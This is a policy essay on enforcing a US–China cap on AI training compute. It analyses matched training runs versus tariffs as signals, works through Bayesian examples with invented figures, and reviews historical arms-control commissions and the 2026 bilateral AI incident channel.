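A compute cap lacks the clear line between none and some that Schelling liked about "no gas", because a run of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP differs from a run of 10²⁵ only in degree. But the cap in the example is written down, which gives an otherwise arbitrary number some of the prominence he was looking for. Both governments know the figure, so it is an obvious limit for them to return to.

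Repeated small breaches could wear away that prominence. Delaney imagined the United States increasing its computing capacity and the size of its training runs so gradually that China never saw a clear moment to intervene. Matching would not necessarily stop this. Suppose B's largest run is at the cap, each new run is 10 per cent larger than the last, and A matches every increase exactly. After eight rounds, both states would be training models at more than twice the cap, and the limit would be lost even though A had answered every breach proportionately.

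An all-or-none rule would make the first step easier to see, but it can create other difficulties. As 杨 and 张 recall, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2015 that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. The agreement banned this kind of theft entirely, but whether a theft broke it depended on the thief's purpose, which is harder to establish than the theft itself. Recorded attacks traced to groups in China then fell sharply, though analysts pointed out that the fall had begun well before the agreement and might reflect changes inside China's military and cyber agencies.

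Liu Chong, a Chinese analyst, doubts that AI will offer any lasting line of this sort. He runs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Liu argued that AI is changing too quickly for governments to fix a clear boundary between safe and dangerous systems, according to 최 in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean news report of September 2026 that relayed the South China Morning Post. He proposed that governments adjust the level of their response as the risk changes, rather than set abstract red lines.

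Liu wanted the United States and China to agree first on a common vocabulary. They would decide how much independent behaviour makes an AI system dangerous, which actions by a model count as a security incident, and when rising risk means developers should slow or stop training. He did not ask them to share their technology or adopt the same industrial policy.

The United States and China need shared terms. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". jacquesthibs (2026) noted in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". An American official who set the limit at intelligence recursion might think Zhipu was about to breach it, while the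 company thought it was describing an ordinary engineering goal.

Liu's levels concern how governments should manage a growing danger, not how they should punish each other. Applied to punishment, though, the idea could solve part of the measurement problem. A treaty could put overruns into bands and attach a response to each:

| Size of run | Response the treaty allows |
|---|---|
| Up to twice the cap | The other side may withhold one report until the offender makes its next run smaller by the same amount |
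| Two to ten times the cap | The other side may suspend all data exchanges and restrict chip sales |
| Above ten times the cap | The other side may leave the treaty |

B's run of 1.3 × 10²⁵ would fall in the first band, as would any figure from 1.04 to 1.56 × 10²⁵, so A's uncertainty about the size of the run would no longer affect the size of its response. A would still need to be confident that B had exceeded the cap. B would know the penalty in advance, whether or not it resembled the breach.

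Such a scheme resembles Schelling's approach in that each boundary between bands is a conspicuous line. It also has the same weakness, because B could stop just short of a line, for example by training at 1.9 times the cap, and accept the lost report as a minor penalty. If the bands moved as the risk changed, as Liu seems to want, A could be tempted to move them after B's run but before responding to it. To prevent this, the two governments would have to agree on each change before it applied, which would make the system slower than the technology it was meant to follow.

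### Which limits have a natural match

A natural match is an act that both sides count the same way and that the responder can perform openly and later undo. Scheduled reports and inspection visits best allow such a response. A government can respond to a late report by delaying one of its own, or to a cancelled visit by cancelling one in return, even if the two governments disagree about the value of what they missed.

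A breach of a computation ceiling has a natural match only when it is large or when both sides accept the same count of the computation used. B's admitted run at 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies, although A would find a matching run of its own hard to reverse. For the three combined runs, A has a natural way to match B's conduct but not the quantity of computation.

Limits on chip clusters fall somewhere in between. Chips are easy to count, but if the rule is that every large cluster must be declared, a breach is awkward to match. If A secretly built a cluster the same size as B's, B would not know about the response unless A announced it, and then the cluster would no longer be secret. A could instead refuse to let inspectors into a cluster of that size, which would have the same effect as B's breach and leave A free to admit them later.

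A breach of a limit on capability or automated research currently has no natural match. A would have to show that its model had become more dangerous by the same amount as B's. MIRI points out that even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a single task, such as finding flaws in software. Further training and better tools can also make a model more capable after release, so two models that were equal on the day A responded might not be equal a few months later.

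## Whether a matched AI response can be told from an attempt to get ahead

China gained little from closing the American consulate in Chengdu beyond sending a message, but a state that answers a forbidden training run with one of its own also gets a stronger model. So even if State A matches State B's run exactly, B still has to decide whether A is punishing a breach or doing what it already wanted to do.

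Suppose A is either a reciprocator or an opportunist. A reciprocator exceeds the cap only in response to a breach, and would go back under it if B did. An opportunist would exceed the cap anyway to gain an advantage. Both would announce the run in the same words, because an opportunist would want its run to look like a response. B can therefore end the dispute by complying if A is a reciprocator, but will fall behind if it complies and A is an opportunist.

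### Signals that cost a liar more

Political scientists usually advise a government in B's position to look for costly signals, which are acts that the wrong kind of state would be unwilling to perform. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give the example of mobilising troops in a crisis. Mobilising is expensive, so a government that cared little about the dispute would be less likely to do it. The act need not be costly for an honest sender, as Yoder points out, but it must be costly enough to deter a dishonest one.

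A training run over the cap fails this test. An opportunist pays for the chips and electricity, as a reciprocator does, but it gets a model it already wanted, so the run may even appeal more to the opportunist. Nor does the run clearly show that A cares about B's breach. A government that hardly cared about the breach wouldn't put a tariff on B's cars, because that would make cars more expensive in A, but it might happily train a bigger model.

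A can try to make up for this by adding a costly signal to its promise to stop. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies the possible costs by when the sender pays and whether its later conduct affects what it pays. The table applies his scheme to an invented case in which A promises to delete its new model once B complies:

| Type of cost | When A pays | Does keeping the promise save A money or trouble? | Example |
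|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | A scraps some of its AI chips |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, A recovers what it paid | A leaves a deposit with a third country, which returns it after the deletion |
| Instalment | Later | No | A pays for B's inspectors to stay for five years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, A pays only if it breaks the promise | A's president makes the promise in public and would be disgraced by breaking it |

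Real signals often combine these kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year for a NATO base. But a sender can stop bearing an instalment cost. A might send the inspectors home after a year, so B would want further assurance that A won't.

Quek tested all four types in controlled experiments. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If that holds for governments, A would do better to leave a modest deposit than to make a modest sacrifice. But Quek's main examples concern threats, where the other side is unsure whether a state will fight, whereas B is unsure whether A will stop.

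### What B should infer from a run and from a tariff

A worked example shows how much B's own conduct affects what it learns about A. The figures are invented, since nobody has measured them for any real state. B initially puts the chance that A is an opportunist at 0.2. An opportunist would exceed the cap with probability 0.9 whatever B did. If B knows it has broken the cap, it expects a reciprocator to match the breach with probability 0.6. If B believes it has complied, it expects a reciprocator to exceed the cap only by mistake, with probability 0.05.

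Suppose that, of a thousand states like A, 200 are opportunists and 800 are reciprocators. After a breach that B knows about, 180 opportunists and 480 reciprocators would exceed the cap. Opportunists account for 180 of these 660 runs, so when B sees A's run, the probability it assigns to A being an opportunist rises from 0.2 to only 0.27. If B believes it complied, it expects the same 180 opportunists but only 40 reciprocators to exceed the cap. Opportunists would then account for 180 of 220 runs, and the probability would rise to 0.82.

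Now suppose that A's usual answer to a breach is a costly tariff, and that B sees the tariff but no run over the cap. An opportunist would do this with probability 0.1, because it would normally go for the bigger model. A reciprocator would do it with probability 0.5 after a real breach and 0.05 by mistake. B's suspicion changes as follows:

| A's response | B knows it broke the cap | B believes it complied |
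|---|---|---|
| Training run over the cap | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Costly tariff and no run | 0.05 | 0.33 |

A guilty B learns from the tariff that A is probably not trying to get ahead. An innocent B becomes more suspicious after either response, but only the run makes opportunism the most likely explanation. In the opening case, B had to be more than two-thirds sure that A would keep its side of the bargain before going back under the cap. If an innocent B used the same standard to decide whether to stay under the cap, the tariff would leave its confidence in A right at that threshold, and the run would push it well below.

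B also has to work out what A is punishing, and there the tariff can do worse. Suppose B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that one of its companies has broken the cap without telling the government. If A responds with a training run, B should raise that estimate to 56 per cent, because reciprocators seldom exceed the cap without a reason. If A puts a tariff on cars and doesn't explain it, B learns less. Governments tax foreign cars for many reasons, so suppose that a reciprocator would do so with probability 0.3 even if nobody had broken the cap. The results are:

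| A's response | Chance that a company in B broke the cap (0.30 before) | Chance that A is an opportunist (0.20 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Training run over the cap | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Tariff with no explanation | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Tariff that A says is for a forbidden run | 0.75 | 0.12 |

B therefore learns less about whether it has done anything wrong from an unexplained tariff than from a training run, but more about A's ambitions in AI. B learns more about both from an explained tariff than from the run, but only because the example assumes that A would falsely blame a forbidden run for a tariff with probability 0.05. If A's government used AI as an excuse to protect its carmakers as often as it taxed cars for other reasons, B would learn nothing from the explanation, and the last row would be the same as the one above it.

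### When the tariff looks worse

The tariff's advantage depends on the numbers in the example, and other plausible numbers would remove it. Much depends on which response is customary. If reciprocators matched 90 per cent of known breaches and answered only 5 per cent with tariffs, a guilty B would learn nothing about A's type from a run, and its suspicion would stay at 0.2. A tariff would raise it to 0.33, because B would wonder why A had departed from the usual response. This fits Schelling's observation that breaking a pattern attracts attention.

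B's suspicion also depends on which goods A taxes. Taxing the AI servers that B exports, instead of cars, would protect A's own manufacturers. If an opportunist would do this with probability 0.8, while staying under the cap for the moment, and a reciprocator would do it with probability 0.5, a guilty B's suspicion rises to 0.29, slightly more than after a training run. A penalty closer to the offence is easier to connect with it but may also be more useful to a state that wants to win the race.

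A tariff also reassures B only if B can tell that A isn't secretly training a forbidden model. If there is a 0.5 probability that an opportunist would use a public tariff to conceal a training run, a guilty B learns nothing from the tariff, and an innocent B's suspicion of A rises to 0.71.

A training run can look less suspicious if it soon follows an alleged breach, as the runs B sees usually do. The 0.9 in the example covers an opportunist exceeding the cap at any time. If an opportunist had a 90 per cent chance of exceeding the cap within a year and no preference among the months, its chance in any one month would be about 17.5 per cent. A run within a month of the breach would then lower a guilty B's suspicion to 0.07 and raise an innocent B's only to 0.47. But a sensible opportunist would wait for a breach, or a rumour of one, so timing gives B only limited reassurance.

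B's starting view of A may matter more than any of these changes, and none of them affects it. If B begins with a suspicion of 0.5, a matched run raises it to 0.6 even when B knows it broke the cap, while the tariff would lower it to 0.17. The matched run still leaves B more suspicious than the tariff would, but B now thinks A was probably waiting for an excuse, even though A answered a real breach with an exact match.

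### Why a promise to stop is hard to believe

Schelling observed that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the target also believes "and if you do I won't". Yoder adds that a target may sensibly refuse to give way if it doubts this assurance, because it expects to suffer whatever it does. B has more reason than usual to doubt the assurance after a matched run.

Changes in power cause part of the difficulty. A weaker state has reason to cooperate with a stronger one whatever it wants in the long run, so its good behaviour today is a poor guide to what it will do once it is stronger. Yoder thinks this is why Americans found China's intentions so hard to judge in the early 2000s. China was cooperating, but even a hostile China would have had reason to cooperate while it grew. A matched training run adds to this problem because it makes A stronger, and B then has to trust a promise that A made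 before it had the model.

Patell and Guest examine a more extreme version, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, since fear of that could drive one of them to attack first. They worry that the gains from breaking such a promise could outweigh any consequence that looks severe today, and that the country's intentions could change, either because new people take office or because the same people come to want more once they can get it. If A matches B's run in good faith and then elects a new government, that government inherits the model and the promise but may not intend to keep the promise.

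A run slightly over a cap would give A far less than the dominance Patell and Guest have in mind, so B has less to fear and A does not need to prove as much. They also argue that restraint is easier to demonstrate when the other side is unsure what the technology can do and what its owner wants. A may only need to make B somewhat less afraid.

Public promises are a weak way to show limited intent. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Yoder cites experiments in which the public penalised leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or did not penalise broken assurances at all. If A's voters react in the same way, its president would risk less by breaking a public promise to delete the model after B complied than by backing down from a public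 threat to keep it until then.

B may also have trouble telling the actions of A's government from those of A's companies. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers regularly treated its abilities as evidence of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. If a company in A exceeded the cap on its own initiative during a dispute with B, officials in B might well mistake this for the government's response.

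### Making the response less useful to an opportunist

B's inspectors could help by watching A's response. Suppose they confirm the size of A's training run and then see A destroy the finished model. An opportunist would be training a model it could never use, so the chance that it would agree to this might fall from 0.9 to 0.1. A guilty B's suspicion of A would then be 0.04 and an innocent B's 0.33. These figures are almost the same as after a tariff, and the response would still resemble the offence.

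But a model that A can't use does B no harm. B dislikes A's run because it makes A stronger, which is also what an opportunist wants from it. So any safeguard that removes the temptation to get ahead would remove most of the punishment too.

A might avoid this problem by placing its model in escrow, locked under joint control. If B deleted its own forbidden model by an agreed date, inspectors would destroy A's, and if B refused, A could unlock its model. Patell and Guest list escrow among the measures they consider speculative, partly because some of them depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Escrow also wouldn't help an innocent B, which would have no forbidden model to delete.

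Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying their proposed treaty could leak sensitive information. A would be letting B watch it train a more advanced model than the treaty allows, and might refuse inspection for that reason alone, even if it were only reciprocating. B would therefore have to be careful not to treat every refusal as proof that A is trying to get ahead.

A stated end date does not at first help B tell a reciprocator from an opportunist, because either can easily promise to delete its model on 1 June. A guilty B's suspicion that A is an opportunist therefore stays at 0.27. When the date arrives, B can check whether A kept the promise. If a reciprocator would let inspectors confirm the deletion with probability 0.95 and an opportunist with probability 0.1, a confirmed deletion lowers that suspicion to 0.04. Until then A still has the model, and B may not wait if the dispute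 is serious. An end date suits a tariff better, because A can write the tariff to lapse on that date unless the government renews it.

### Finding out before responding

The notice that the law of countermeasures normally requires also fails to distinguish the two kinds of state if A only announces its plans, because an opportunist can give sixty days' notice of a run it always meant to make. Notice becomes useful when B can reply and A has to decide how to respond.

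Suppose that A accuses an innocent B before responding, and that opportunists and reciprocators each make false accusations as often as they would otherwise have made unjustified runs. The accusation alone raises B's suspicion to 0.82. B then offers to open the data centre to a joint inspection. A reciprocator would accept with probability 0.9, but an opportunist would accept with probability 0.2 because it would rather keep its excuse. B's suspicion falls to 0.5 if A accepts and rises to 0.97 if A refuses. The offer also gives A some evidence that B is innocent, since a guilty B would probably be slower to make it.

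Joint fact-finding should also make mistaken responses rarer. If it cut a reciprocator's chance of a mistaken run from 0.05 to 0.01, though, an innocent B that did face one would have a suspicion of A of 0.96, because A would have gone ahead despite a procedure designed to stop it.

In 1972, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), American and Soviet negotiators created a body for such questions. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission in which either side could ask about compliance and about "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The wording let a government raise something odd without first calling it a violation. Because the commission met in private, officials could more easily explain or change what they were doing without appearing to give in.

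In 1973 the United States noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. New missile silos would have broken an agreement signed alongside the treaty. Soviet representatives said the silos were for launch-control crews, and the Americans concluded that this was true after watching the silos for several years. The Soviet Union complained in turn that shelters the Americans had put over some of their own silos during construction blocked the view from satellites. The United States later made the shelters smaller.

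The commission could not settle a dispute when one side was determined to deny the facts. In 1983 the United States found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that it thought the treaty prohibited. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. So the commission worked best when the accused government was innocent or willing to adjust, and these are the cases that trouble the sceptics most.

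A training run would be a harder case for such a commission than a silo was. The Americans could keep photographing the silos while they waited for an explanation. A training run might be over before the commission first met, and from outside, chips used to train a forbidden model look the same as chips used to answer customers' questions. A commission for a compute cap would therefore need prompt access to records inside the data center.

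The MIRI draft includes some of what such a body would need. It gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first, and lists challenge inspections among the ways to find undeclared chips. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. Other countries could join later, but until they did, only the accuser and the accused could judge a dispute between the two. The old commission had the same weakness, and it helped only as long as both governments wanted an answer.

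The draft's enforcement measures include sanctions, disruption, visa bans and export controls on chips, none of which gives A a forbidden model. Visa bans probably avoid the ambiguity of a matched run, since an opportunist would gain almost nothing from them. Disruption doesn't, because a state that wants to lead in AI gains when its rival's project fails. If an opportunist would sabotage B's data centre as readily as train a bigger model, B should draw the same conclusion from either act. The coalition would be in a better position if other members had agreed that the target was dangerous, since they would have less to gain from helping A win.

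### What the US–China channel covers

The United States and China have no commission of this kind. After meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng on 20 September 2026, Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that he didn't explain how it would work. Five days later the White House announced a dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is much the same but refers to AI, and neither passage defines an incident.

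Public descriptions of the channel mostly concern accidents. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, a government might use the channel to warn of a rogue AI system anywhere in the world, or to explain that one of its own systems had done something that looked like an attack. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would alert each other to "serious incidents" and that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstanding, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. In these examples, a government shares something it already knows rather than asking the other government about a suspected violation.

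The channel could still cover more than that. Before the November summit, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the channel, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He suggested a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash as possible incidents. If a stolen model counted, one government would be using the channel to accuse companies in the other's country.

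One such allegation already existed. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, suggested that the two countries could discuss sensitive subjects such as distillation at later meetings, and said substantive discussion would come only after they had built some trust. That would leave an active dispute out of the early talks.

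Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not settle what the channel covers. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither government appears to have published terms for the channel, and the main reports of the summit don't describe a separate session of the dialogue.

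The Chinese account of the summit left out the rule Bessent had described on human involvement in military decisions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the foreign ministry mentioned preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but not specific limits on military systems.

The setting of the talks could also affect how each side interprets a penalty. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue, in September, was part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). If officials discuss AI and tariffs in the same talks, the United States could easily explain that a tariff was a response to an AI breach, but China could just as easily suspect that the accusation was a bargaining move over trade. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to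 reduce urgent AI risks* recommended keeping talks on export controls separate and putting off red lines until the two governments had rebuilt some minimal trust.

Limiting the channel to accidents may help it last. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. The two governments held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not survive the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

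A channel full of accusations might not last either, but one that excluded them would not help a government decide whether to respond to a suspected breach. The old commission's language about ambiguous situations suggests a compromise. Under a future cap, A could report an unexplained surge in activity at one of B's data centres and ask what it was. B could answer without conceding that it had been accused of anything, and A would have to hear the answer before it could plausibly call its own training run a response.
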